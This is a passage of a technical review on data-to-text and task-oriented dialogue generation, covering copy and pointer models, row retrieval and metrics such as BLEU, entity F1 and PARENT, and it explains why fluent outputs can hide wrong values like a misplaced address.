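This model has no *p*<sub>g</sub>, so it chooses directly between table values and words such as "the". If it chooses a table value, it outputs a placeholder such as "valero_address", which identifies both the row and the slot, whereas a plain "[address]" identifies only the slot. A program then looks up the address.

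But the model can still write "Valero is located at" and follow it with the placeholder for the hospital's address. The keys for the two addresses share the vector for "address" and differ only in the vector for the place, so both should score well after "located at". If the scores are 3.0 and 2.8, the odds between the two addresses are only 55 to 45. The earlier choice of "Valero" affects this step only through the model's internal state, and no rule requires both choices to come from the same row.

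The network scored 48.0 on entity F1, a measure of how well the values in the replies match those in human replies. A rule-based system with templates scored 43.8, and a second group of crowd workers scored 60.7. But when people rated the replies for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, the rule-based system scored 3.96 and the network 3.70.

Mem2Seq, a 2018 model that Wu developed with colleagues, points to a single item instead of adding up the scores of repeated values as the copy formula does. Its memory contains the table's triples and the words of the conversation. At each step, it calculates attention over this memory, usually several times. If the final attention is highest on a special "no copy" position, the next word comes from the vocabulary. Otherwise, the model copies the value from the triple with the highest weight. It can still copy the wrong address if another row's address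 has the highest weight.

Mem2Seq's entity F1 was 33.4 on the in-car data overall, but only 20.0 on navigation. Eric and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable, because they counted placeholders instead of the final values. Wu says Mem2Seq's two typical errors are copying the wrong entity and producing ungrammatical replies.

Copying was still a large improvement. A model with attention over its input but no copying scored 19.9. When a driver asked it about grocery stores, it answered that Chef Chu's is located at 593 Arrowhead Way. Chef Chu's is a Chinese restaurant and was not in the table the model was given. Another table in Wu's thesis lists it at that address, so the model had probably memorised the name and address together.

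### Sketching the reply before pointing

Wu and colleagues combined placeholders with pointing in their global-to-local memory pointer network. The model reads the conversation and gives every item in its memory a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely the reply is to need it. These weights are independent, so several items can have a weight close to 1. The model then writes a sketch such as "[poi] is [distance] away". At each placeholder, a second pointer selects an item from the memory, using the earlier weights as a filter.

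This raised entity F1 to 59.97 on the in-car data, and from Mem2Seq's 20.0 to 52.98 on navigation. In a simpler version of the model, removing the filter lowered the overall score from 57.25 to 45.78. Raters gave the replies 4.15 out of 5 for appropriateness, compared with 3.89 for Mem2Seq's replies and 4.6 for human replies.

Yet the pointer can select a value of the wrong type. Wu reports that the model sometimes filled an address placeholder with "4 miles". In the Valero case, that would give "Valero is located at 4 miles". The model first writes "[address]", then searches the whole memory for a value, including distances, names and words from the conversation. A template system would look only in the address column. The same restriction should be easy to add here and would prevent this error, but the pointer could still select the hospital's address.

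The training method can also teach the model to point to the wrong row. The in-car data do not show which cell a value in a reply came from, so Wu and colleagues trained the model to point to the last item in memory with the same value. For example, a reference reply might say that the hospital is 5 miles away. In the eight-row table, the last row with "5 miles" belongs to Willows Market, a grocery store. Unless "5 miles" has already come up in the conversation, training rewards the model for pointing to Willows Market and penalises it for pointing to the hospital's distance. The reply is still correct because both distances are the same, but with another table, pointing to the wrong row could produce the wrong distance.

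Wu and colleagues also found that the model had trouble when several rows matched the request, for example when the user had more than one doctor's appointment. It also sometimes wrote the wrong sketch, which led it to copy the wrong value.

### Choosing the row first

Qin and colleagues tried to keep values from the wrong row out of replies by having their system select one row before writing. Its row retriever represents the conversation as the sum of its word vectors and each row as the sum of its cell vectors. The retriever compares the conversation with the rows in three rounds, calculates a probability for each row and keeps the most probable one.

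For the request "Address to the gas station", the retriever should choose the Valero row. The table has eight rows and five columns, so the model marks the five cells of that row with 1 and the other 35 with 0. As it writes the reply, it scores each column from the column's name. After "Valero is located at", the address column should score highest. The model multiplies the column scores by the row marks, so Valero's address keeps its high score and the hospital's address, which is in another row, gets 0.

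The equations as printed don't completely rule out the other rows, because the model adds the results to its other scores before converting them into probabilities, and a score of 0 doesn't mean a probability of 0. This may make little difference in practice. In Qin and colleagues' example, the probabilities of the five cells in the Valero row add up to 1, and the address has a probability of 0.817.

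The dataset doesn't say which row each reply is based on, so the researchers tried two ways of training the retriever. In the first, distant supervision, they assumed the right row was the one with the most values appearing anywhere in the conversation. In one example, Valero's row has four matches: the name, "gas station", the address and "road block nearby". The row for Teavana, a tea shop, has only "road block nearby", so every turn of the conversation is labelled with the Valero row. Some turns get the wrong label if a driver asks about a gas station and then about a hospital.

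The second method trains the retriever together with the model that writes the reply, so that errors in the reply can correct the choice of row. Picking the most probable row is an abrupt choice, and small changes to the retriever's weights usually have no effect on it, which gives training nothing to work with. The researchers replaced it during training with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. If *a*ⱼ is the probability of row *j*, its approximate mark is

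$$T_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log a_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log a_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

where *g*ⱼ is random noise and τ is a constant. The smaller τ is, the closer the result comes to choosing a single row. Leaving out the noise, two rows with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those values when τ is 1, but get 0.88 and 0.12 when τ is 0.2. The researchers first trained the retriever with the guessed labels and then used this method to refine it.

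They compared the results with earlier models, including DSR, which builds a representation of what the user wants and uses it to query the table indirectly. A reply with several values counted as consistent if all of them were in the row that the matching procedure had picked. Human experts rated correctness from 1 to 5. These are the results for navigation:

| Model | Consistent replies (%) | Entity F1 | Correctness |
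|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 38.1 | 20.0 | 4.29 |
| DSR | 70.3 | 52.0 | 4.59 |
| Row retriever, distant supervision | 65.8 | 51.6 | 4.53 |
| Row retriever, Gumbel-Softmax | 72.1 | 54.5 | 4.64 |

The retriever nearly doubled Mem2Seq's consistency. But DSR, which doesn't select a row explicitly, scored only 1.8 points below the better version of the retriever and above the other version. Explicit row selection therefore seems to help a little, but much of the improvement over Mem2Seq was possible without it.

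More than a quarter of the replies with several values were still inconsistent by this measure. Some may have taken all their values from a single row other than the expected one. If the retriever picks the hospital, the reply will be "Stanford Childrens Health is located at 899 Ames Ct", which agrees with the table but doesn't answer the question. A driver would probably notice that. But a driver who has already heard about Valero and only asks "What's the address?" couldn't tell from the reply "899 Ames Ct" that the address was wrong.

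### Questions that need several rows

The method assumes that one row contains everything the reply needs. Qin and colleagues checked this on the test data by counting replies whose values were all in the most relevant row. These made up 95% of replies for navigation, 90% for CamRest (a set of restaurant dialogues) and 80% for weather. Most of the weather exceptions were replies such as "It's not rainy today" when the table listed "sunny". If those count as supported by a row, the weather figure rises to 99%.

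The assumption therefore fits these datasets well. But the figures depend on the crowd workers' requests, which were usually for a single place, forecast or appointment. In one dialogue from Eric and colleagues, a driver asks about an optometrist appointment, and the assistant replies that there are three, "with Alex, your sister, and Jeff". That reply needs three rows. In an example from Wu, the assistant offers two grocery stores, one 2 miles away and the other 4. A model restricted to one row can't copy both distances. It also can't reliably answer "Is the hospital closer than Valero?", because it has only one of the two distances.

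Even a reply that uses one row can depend on the others. The answer to "Where is the nearest grocery store?" is Sigona Farmers Market, 3 miles away. All of its values are in one row, but the system has to compare 3 miles with the 5 miles to Willows Market to find that row. Qin and colleagues' retriever has no separate step for comparing numbers. It might learn that "1 miles" often goes with "nearest", but it would have to learn the order of the distances from examples. The 95% figure counts such a question as support for the assumption, however hard it is to choose the row.

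Consistency also fell as the number of rows in the table rose from one to five. A real database of gas stations would be much larger, so a conventional query would probably have to narrow it down first.

The memory pointer network, which can copy from any row, did better than the row retriever on the in-car data as a whole, with an entity F1 of 59.97 against 53.7. On navigation, where the one-row assumption holds best, the row retriever was slightly ahead, at 54.5 against 52.98. These results fit the idea that restricting the model to one row helps only where one row is enough. But Qin and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain and split the weather data into more columns, so the comparison is rough.

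### Pretrained models without placeholders

Pretrained language models gave researchers a reason to drop placeholders. Symbols such as "[restaurant_address]" do not occur in the ordinary text GPT-2 learned from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Task-Oriented Dialogue System as Natural Language Generation* that these symbols prevent a model from making full use of what it learned in pretraining. They replaced the placeholders in an existing GPT-2 dialogue system with the actual values and added up to three database results to its input as text.

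They tested the systems on 500 dialogues with a simulated user. Precision and recall here measure how accurately and how completely a system supplies the details the user wants. The book rate is the share of bookings that match all the user's requirements.

| System | Precision | Recall | Book rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with placeholders | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.34 |
| GPT-2 with actual values | 0.78 | 0.92 | 81.33 |
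| GPT-Adapter-CopyNet | 0.79 | 0.95 | 90.97 |
| The same without copying | 0.76 | 0.94 | 85.45 |

Without placeholders, precision and the book rate both fell. Wang and colleagues attribute both drops to entity inconsistency, because GPT-2 has no component that keeps names, postcodes and other values the same throughout a dialogue. Recall rose, so some of the fall in precision may instead come from the system volunteering details the user didn't ask for. People who talked to both systems succeeded slightly more often with the one that wrote actual values, in 72% of 100 dialogues against 69%.

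To repair the damage, Wang and colleagues built GPT-Adapter-CopyNet. They kept GPT-2's original weights fixed, trained small added layers called adapters, and put a copy mechanism on top. Its formula is the same mixture as before, with the weight on copying written as *g*<sub>c</sub> instead of 1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>. The book rate rose above that of the original system, and 76% of the human dialogues succeeded. Precision rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, although Wang and colleagues say that the new design solves the problem well. When they restored the placeholders and kept the adapters and copying, precision was 0.85, so copying did not replace placeholders on this measure.

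The researchers also tested the approach on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. The share of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable entity fell from 84.4% to 79.6% without placeholders, and rose to 85.8% with adapters and copying. But to compare the systems, they turned the values in the output back into placeholders before scoring. This could hide values from the wrong row, because "200 Alester Ave" and "899 Ames Ct" would both become "[address]".

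Later systems returned to selecting information before writing. *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End to End Task Oriented Dialog* has the model first generate the relevant entity, restricted to a permitted list, and then use it as input for the reply. This substantially reduced inconsistency.

DialoKG (Rony, Usbeck and Lehmann, 2022) selects individual facts instead of one row. It scores the entities and slots in the table for relevance to the user's question, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and blocks GPT-2's attention to all other facts. Since the selected facts can come from several rows, the system could in principle answer a question that compares two places. It also marks which words belong to the same entity and the same fact. The researchers wanted to prevent output such as "4 miles is located at 792 Bedoin Street Starbucks away", in which the values are swapped.

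DialoKG reached an entity F1 of 65.9 on the in-car data, compared with 59.6 for the memory pointer network and 53.7 for Qin and colleagues' row retriever. On the CamRest restaurant dialogues, blocking the irrelevant facts raised entity F1 from 68.4 to 75.6, more than any other single part of the system. But human raters scored DialoKG only slightly higher for correctness than the next best system they tested, at 4.01 out of 5 against 3.94. DialoKG still writes its values token by token, as large language models usually do when they receive a table as text in a prompt. It can write the wrong address if the selected facts include both Valero's and the hospital's.

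## Why fluent text hides wrong values

A sentence that gives the hospital's address as Valero's still reads as normal English. Many scores for generated text compare it with a reference text, and these scores often change little when a value is wrong. A reader without the record has even less information for detecting the error.

### What BLEU counts

BLEU is the best known of these scores. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a measure of how close a machine translation is to a professional human one, and researchers later adopted it for data-to-text generation. BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares:

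$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here *p*ₙ is the share for n-grams of length *n*, *c* is the number of words in the output, and *r* is the number in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "Valero is a gas station 2 miles away at 200 Alester Ave", which has 12 words. The table shows the matching n-grams and the score for four possible outputs.

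| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Valero is a gas station 5 miles away at 200 Alester Ave" | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 73.5 |
| "Valero is a gas station 2 miles away at 899 Ames Ct" | 9/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 1 | 71.0 |
| "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave" | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.72 | 53.6 |
| "The gas station Valero at 200 Alester Ave lies 2 miles from here" | 9/13 | 5/12 | 2/11 | 1/10 | 1 | 26.9 |

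The last sentence gives every value correctly but has by far the lowest score. It puts the values in a different order, with different words between them, so only one of its ten four-word sequences occurs in the reference. The sentence with the wrong distance scores almost three times as high. It also scores higher than the sentence that leaves the distance out, so a system that doesn't know the distance would get a higher BLEU score by guessing.

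Writing "two" instead of "2" gives the same score of 73.5 as the false distance "5", because both break the same n-grams. The score depends more on a wrong word's position than on its meaning, since an error in the middle of the sentence breaks up to four four-word sequences, while an error in the last word breaks only one. Ending the sentence with "200 Alester St" instead of "200 Alester Ave" would therefore score 90.4, although the driver might end up on another street.

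Errors affect BLEU even less over a whole test set, because BLEU adds up the n-gram counts of all the sentences before it calculates the shares. A system could reproduce every reference word for word, except for writing "5 miles" instead of "2 miles" in one sentence in ten. If all the sentences are as long as this one, its BLEU would be 97.5, which is 2.5 points below a perfect score. In practice, cleaning the restaurant data removed most of TGen's slot errors but changed its BLEU only slightly.

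BLEU did work well for its original purpose. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate how three machine systems and two humans translated 50 Chinese sentences. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for those who also knew Chinese. But the five translators differed greatly in quality, so these correlations show that BLEU can rank a poor system below a good one, not that it can find a wrong number in a good sentence.

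Papineni and colleagues supplemented BLEU with a second metric that searches the output for each name in the reference. Even human translators matched each other on only about 80% of names from Romance languages and about 60% from Arabic and Chinese, where the same name has several English spellings. Such a metric should suit data-to-text generation better than translation, since the record already specifies the spelling.

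### Comparing meanings instead of words

Later metrics are designed to recognise paraphrases. BERTScore, for example, represents each word by a vector from a language model and compares the vectors, so "two" can match "2". But the vector for "5" is also similar to the vector for "2", because both are small numbers that occur in the same kinds of sentences.

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested 25 metrics by deliberately changing good texts. For data-to-text generation, some of the changes introduced wrong values, such as moving a cricketer's birth from 1990 to 1950 or replacing the name Phillips with James. Fifteen computer science graduates judged how much each type of change altered the meaning, and the researchers compared these judgments with the drop in each metric's score. If people lower a text's score from 1 to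 0.3 and a metric lowers it only to 0.95, the metric understates the drop by 0.65.

BERTScore and two similar metrics, BLEURT and MoverScore, had been among the best at predicting human ratings. Yet changing names or numbers in translations lowered these metrics' scores much less than it lowered human scores. On data-to-text outputs, most metrics failed to detect added text or missing names. These were 2021 versions, but the problem persists. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested six ways of comparing texts by their vectors on short hotel descriptions written by a language model. The similarity was always high because source and output were about the same hotel, and small unsupported details barely affected it.

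In that study, plain word overlap between a text and its source did better than most of the newer methods, with a correlation of 0.63 with human judgements of whether the text contained errors. Measuring overlap with the source instead of a reference matters more than the choice of formula, because a word that appears nowhere in the source is a fair sign that something was invented. This check would not help with the hospital's address, because the address is in the table.

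### Better scores and less support from the table

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* found that reference-based scores can also move in the wrong direction. The study compared left-to-right models (GPT-2 and GPT-Neo) with diffusion models (MDLM and LLaDA), which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. The models described the highlighted cells of 500 ToTTo tables. Their prompts included zero, one, three, five or ten similar tables with human-written descriptions. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of LLaDA on 5,000 training examples.

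BLEU compared each output with the reference text, and an entailment model estimated the probability that the output followed from the table. LLaDA's two scores diverged.

| Worked examples | BLEU | Entailment | BLEU, fine-tuned | Entailment, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
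| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0 when the prompt included five examples instead of none, but entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. BLEU alone would suggest that the examples nearly doubled the quality of the output. Fine-tuning produced the highest BLEU in the study, 24.15, but also LLaDA's lowest entailment, 0.355. That entailment score looks like an outlier, since the fine-tuned and original models were about equal on entailment with five or ten examples.

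One of the study's examples suggests why the scores diverge. The highlighted cells give a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). The reference reads "Alma Jodorowsky had the role of Evelyn in the 2016 film Kids in Love", but no cell names the actress. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn, and the fine-tuned copy named Colin Hanks. Like the headline models that added weekdays, LLaDA added the kind of detail that such texts usually contain.

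BLEU encourages fluent text with wrong values. An output that copied the reference but replaced Alma Jodorowsky with Maisie Williams would score 83.9, while "Evelyn is a role in the 2016 film Kids in Love", which the table cells fully support, would score 46.3.

The researchers also read 30 outputs from each model, all generated with three examples in the prompt. GPT-2 often went off topic and produced no faithful texts. LLaDA usually stayed on topic, and 47% of its outputs were faithful, but this fell to 27% after fine-tuning. The share with a substituted entity, such as a wrong person, rose from 23% to 40%, while BLEU rose from 21.8 to 23.3. So the errors became harder to see as the text became more like the references.

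The rise from 23% to 40% is a difference of five texts, which could easily be chance. At least some of the "substitutions" are additions, because the input held no name to replace. The entailment scores are also rough. GPT-2, a far weaker model than LLaDA, scored 0.518 without examples, about the same as LLaDA with five. The study left out larger systems so that others could repeat it on a single graphics card, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it doesn't estimate how often current models make such errors. It does show, at least on the automatic scores, that BLEU can rise while support from the table falls.

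### What a reader can notice

Bad grammar used to warn readers that a system had made a mistake. A reader who sees "1 miles away" or "it will not be drizzle" notices the error and may distrust the rest of the text. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Dušek and Kasner (2024) call fluency "solved" for large language models but semantic accuracy still a serious issue. A driver who is wrongly told "Valero is 5 miles away" gets no such warning. The sentence is as grammatical as the correct one and just as plausible, since a gas station can be at any distance.

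Without the record or some other knowledge of the place, a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the number is right. This follows from logic, but experiments can show how well people spot wrong numbers when they have a way to check.

People often miss a wrong name that fits the context, even when they know the right one. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. They warned the students that some questions might be impossible to answer and always offered "can't say" as an option. The students still answered, on average, 9.74 of the 20 faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In later experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the effect only a little.

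Some of these answers came from ignorance. A separate group from the same student population knew the right name or term only 70% of the time. But earlier experiments that counted only people with the relevant knowledge found a similar rate of such answers, 52%. The effect disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon, who has no connection with the story.

The hospital's address in the Valero sentence is a Moses error, since it is a wrong address where an address belongs. "Valero is located at 4 miles", the kind of output that the memory pointer network sometimes produced, is more like the Nixon error, because it puts a distance there instead. The comparison is loose, because the students were checking a question against their memory. A driver has nothing in memory to check against and so is, if anything, worse placed to notice the error.

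### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes people miss errors. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers who could see the original request then marked errors in the texts. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

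In the table, "inconsistent" means that the text changed or misrepresented information in the request, which is close to being unfaithful to a record. The figures are percentages of texts, excluding those where the model refused to answer.

| Instruction | Inconsistent, crowd | Inconsistent, researchers | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
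| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowd found the fewest. The crowd marked inconsistencies at 58% of the researchers' rate on cautious texts, 33% on texts with no special instruction, and 13% on assertive ones. These percentages don't show whether both groups marked the same texts, so they are not quite detection rates. A hesitant tone may also have led crowd workers to mark correct statements as errors. The researchers' figures rest on about 60 texts for each of the five versions of the instruction (the other two varied how complex the language was).

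Still, the gap is large, and it matters for data-to-text generation because most such text states values without hedging. Neither the correct "Valero is 2 miles away" nor the incorrect "Valero is 5 miles away" includes a word like "probably".

Overall ratings were an even weaker guide to errors. Texts that people found assertive tended to receive higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. In a separate experiment, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A developer who relies on user ratings could therefore build a system that sounds better but is wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues also found that workers marked a response down for factual errors too when it belonged to a different request, although its facts were no worse. They suspect that people first form a general impression, which then influences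 how they judge each kind of error.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that the style and length of an explanation influence users' confidence regardless of the answer's quality. But measuring users' confidence in an answer is different from measuring whether they fail to find an error in it.

### Easy reading

The evidence that smooth prose in itself makes people careless is mixed. *Is less readable liked better?* recounts Song and Schwarz's finding that people noticed the Moses error more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. It also mentions findings against the effect, and *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists several studies that failed to find or replicate benefits from hard-to-read text.

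Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, linked ease to better, not worse, detection of misinformation. They gave 1,019 people either an easy or a difficult task, such as naming two or eight leaders of technology companies, and then asked them to tell true information from false. People who found the task easier felt more confident in their ability to understand current events, and more confident people were better at spotting misinformation. However, the ease came from the earlier task, not from the false statements.

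None of these experiments took a data-to-text sentence with a wrong value and varied only how well it read. The effect of fluency alone is therefore an inference, and a weaker one than it first appears, although the effect of assertive wording has direct support.

### Checking with the source in view

People often miss errors even when they have the source. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in the hotel texts, with each hotel's description beside its text. In one of two easy test items, the description was of a hotel in Dubai, but the text described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the tests, despite a bonus for doing so.

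The workers also marked correct passages as errors, so trust in fluent text can't be the whole explanation. Experts from the company reviewed a sample and found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. The problem was worse with long descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly. A record with four slots is much easier to search, so these figures probably overstate the difficulty of checking a sentence about Valero.

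Most users don't check everything. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These figures are self-reported, and many participants decided whether to check based on how much was at stake. A driver usually asks for an address because looking it up is inconvenient, and checking the answer would be inconvenient too.

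### How much an error matters

Some invented content is harmless. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, trained a model to write Spanish weather forecasts for Galicia from tables of expected weather in 32 zones. For a day of showers, the model predicted that they would be "accompanied by hail", which was not in the table. A meteorologist accepted this because widespread rain in the region brings a chance of hail in some places.

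An automatic check had found 46 such mismatches in 272 forecasts, and the meteorologist judged 12 of them admissible. In four of those 12, the human forecaster's own text also mentioned weather that wasn't in the data. These were one expert's judgments, and the other 34 mismatches were at best partly acceptable. The hail forecast may also contain an error that the paper doesn't discuss. In the forecast, showers are more frequent in the morning, but the table has weak showers in the morning and full showers in the afternoon for all three zones printed in the paper.

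Schmidtová and colleagues estimated the cost of errors to a travel company. Of 60 passages that crowd workers had marked in the hotel texts, 28 contained a real error. Customers would be unlikely to complain about 13 of these and might complain about another 13. With the other two, they would probably want compensation or the company's reputation would suffer. Information that contradicted the hotel's description was the most likely to be costly.

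The meteorologist could excuse the hail because it was a reasonable guess about the actual weather, but even someone who knows the area couldn't excuse a wrong address that way. The sentence places the gas station at 899 Ames Ct, which is the hospital's address, and a driver who trusts it will discover the mistake only on arriving.

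## Counting value errors

Readers often miss wrong values, so researchers count them with scripts, classifiers, paid annotators and, more recently, large language models. Each method compares a text with the record, a reference text or real-world facts, and this choice affects which errors it can find.

### Searching for slots with patterns

The simplest method is a pattern-matching script like the one Dušek and colleagues used to clean the restaurant data and calculate the slot error rate (SER). Its patterns are regular expressions, short formulas that describe sets of strings. For example, a pattern for distance might match any number followed by "mile", "miles" or "mi". The script compares the values it finds with the record, so it would count "4 miles" as a wrong value if the record had 2.

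The script is less reliable on human-written texts because people word things in many ways. It made at least one mistake in 39 of the 200 human-written texts for which it calculated an SER of 4.2%. On 400 outputs from versions of TGen, it made mistakes in only two, because neural generators tend to use common phrases. But when Dušek and colleagues read those 400 outputs, they found missing slots and no wrong values. The test therefore shows that the script can detect omissions and rarely raises a false alarm, but not how well it detects wrong values.

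The script can also put an error in the wrong category. One crowd worker gave Cotto's price range as £20, although it was less than £20 in the record. The script found no price range in that text, so it would count a missing slot instead of a wrong value.

Addresses are harder to check because nobody can list all the possible values in advance. A script can search for the exact string in the record, but it will reject "200 Alester Avenue" if the record abbreviates it to "200 Alester Ave". If a text describes two places, the script also has to check that each value goes with the right place. "Valero is 5 miles away and the hospital is 2 miles away" contains all the right names and distances, but swaps the two distances given in the record.

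Scoring a text with placeholders instead of its values, as Wang and colleagues did on MultiWOZ, can hide a wrong address altogether.

### Comparing values with a human reply

Entity F1, the usual score for values in dialogue systems, is calculated from precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of the system's values that are also in the human reply. Recall *R* is the share of the human's values that are also in the system's reply. The score combines the two:

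$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a driver asks for a gas station and the human reply is "Valero is 2 miles away", which contains two values.

| System's reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Valero is 2 miles away." | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 2 miles away." | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave." | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| "Valero is 5 miles away." | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

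The last reply is false, but it scores the same as a true reply that gives the address instead of the distance. An entity F1 of 60 therefore doesn't mean 40% of the values are wrong. Even crowd workers scored only 60.7 on the in-car data, probably in large part because they chose to mention different details. Entity F1 also doesn't depend on which value is given for which place, so a reply that swaps the distances of Valero and the hospital can get a perfect score.

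### Detecting contradictions in dialogue

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, built a dataset for training and testing programs that check replies directly. They took excerpts from the in-car dialogues and labelled the last reply in each for contradictions with the table, the driver's latest request and the earlier conversation.

One of their examples contains all three kinds of contradiction. The driver has been told about Valero and asks for a route there that avoids heavy traffic. The assistant offers a route to Willows Market "even though with heavy traffic". The wrong destination contradicts both the request and the conversation. The reply also contradicts the table, which lists no traffic on the way to Willows Market. Separate labels help identify replies that agree with the table but describe the wrong place.

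A program created contradictions with the table by replacing values in correct replies, such as changing "gas station" to "grocery store". Annotators rewrote other replies to contradict the request or the conversation, and three people checked each example. The finished dataset has 3,190 excerpts, and 65% of them contain at least one contradiction. When two new annotators relabelled 1,000 examples, agreement was high (kappa 0.81).

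The best model, BART, got all three labels right for 51.3% of the test examples, compared with 93.2% for people. For contradictions with the table alone, its F1 was 0.76 and people's was 0.92. Large tables caused some of the mistakes. With one table of 49 rows, BART reported a contradiction that did not exist. It also missed a contradiction between two replies that gave a clinic's distance first as 2 miles and later as 3.

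Qin and colleagues nevertheless propose the model as a metric, because its results for four dialogue systems correlated at 0.9 with human judgments. Four systems are very few for a correlation. Still, a detector that is often wrong about single replies can rank systems correctly if its mistakes affect all of them about equally. Such a detector would be much less useful for stopping a wrong address before a driver hears it.

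### Extracting facts from basketball reports

Longer texts need another method, because they are not supposed to mention everything in the data. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced RotoWire, a collection of professionally written summaries of basketball games, paired with the games' statistics. The summaries average 337 words and the tables average 628 entries, so an SER would count hundreds of missing slots in even a perfect summary. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), which describes a later system for the same task, reports 3,398 games for training, 727 for validation and 728 for testing.

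Wiseman and colleagues therefore started from the text and checked the facts it states:

1. A program finds every player, team, city and number in a sentence.
2. For each pair, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", a classifier predicts what the number measures, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
3. The program checks whether the resulting fact (Miami Heat, points, 95) is in the table.

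The classifier learns from the human summaries and their tables, so nobody has to label the facts by hand. Some numbers are ambiguous. In one game, Rodney McGruder had 5 rebounds and 5 assists, so a 5 next to his name could mean either, and both labels count as correct in training. On new summaries, the classifier was more than 90% accurate but found only about 60% of the facts that the tables support.

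Relation generation precision is the share of extracted facts that are in the data table. Two related metrics compare the choice and order of facts with those in the human summary, so they don't measure accuracy. The results table shows scores on the validation games for the professional summaries, a template system and two neural models with copy mechanisms.

| Text | Extracted facts found in the table (%) | BLEU |
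|---|---|---|
| Professional summaries | 91.8 | 100 |
| Templates | 99.4 | 6.9 |
| Joint copy model | 47.0 | 10.2 |
| Conditional copy model | 71.1 | 14.5 |

The templates had by far the most accurate facts of the three systems and the lowest BLEU score. More than half of the facts extracted from the joint copy model's texts were not in the table.

Wiseman and colleagues also asked crowd workers to count supported and contradicted facts in single sentences. For the conditional copy model, the workers' counts gave 33% contradicted facts, and the extraction metric gave 31% under the same settings. For the professional summaries, the workers' counts gave 26% and the metric 8%. Both methods gave the model's text a higher error rate, but their rates for the professional summaries differed widely.

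### PARENT

Comparing words is simpler than extracting facts. To allow for unsupported details in references, Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT, a metric that compares a text with both the reference and the table. It uses n-grams, as BLEU does. An n-gram in the output gets full credit if it is in the reference. Otherwise, in the simpler of two versions, its credit is

$$w(g)=\frac{\text{number of words in } g \text{ that occur in the table}}{\text{number of words in } g}$$

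where *g* is the n-gram. PARENT's precision is the average credit for each length from one to four words, combined into a geometric mean. Its recall measures how much of the reference and of the table the output covers, and gives less weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. The final score combines precision and recall.

An output that falsely said the drummer Michael Dahlquist was in the Grateful Dead had a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that correctly said he was from Seattle scored 0.73. PARENT scored the correct output higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.76 for the false one.

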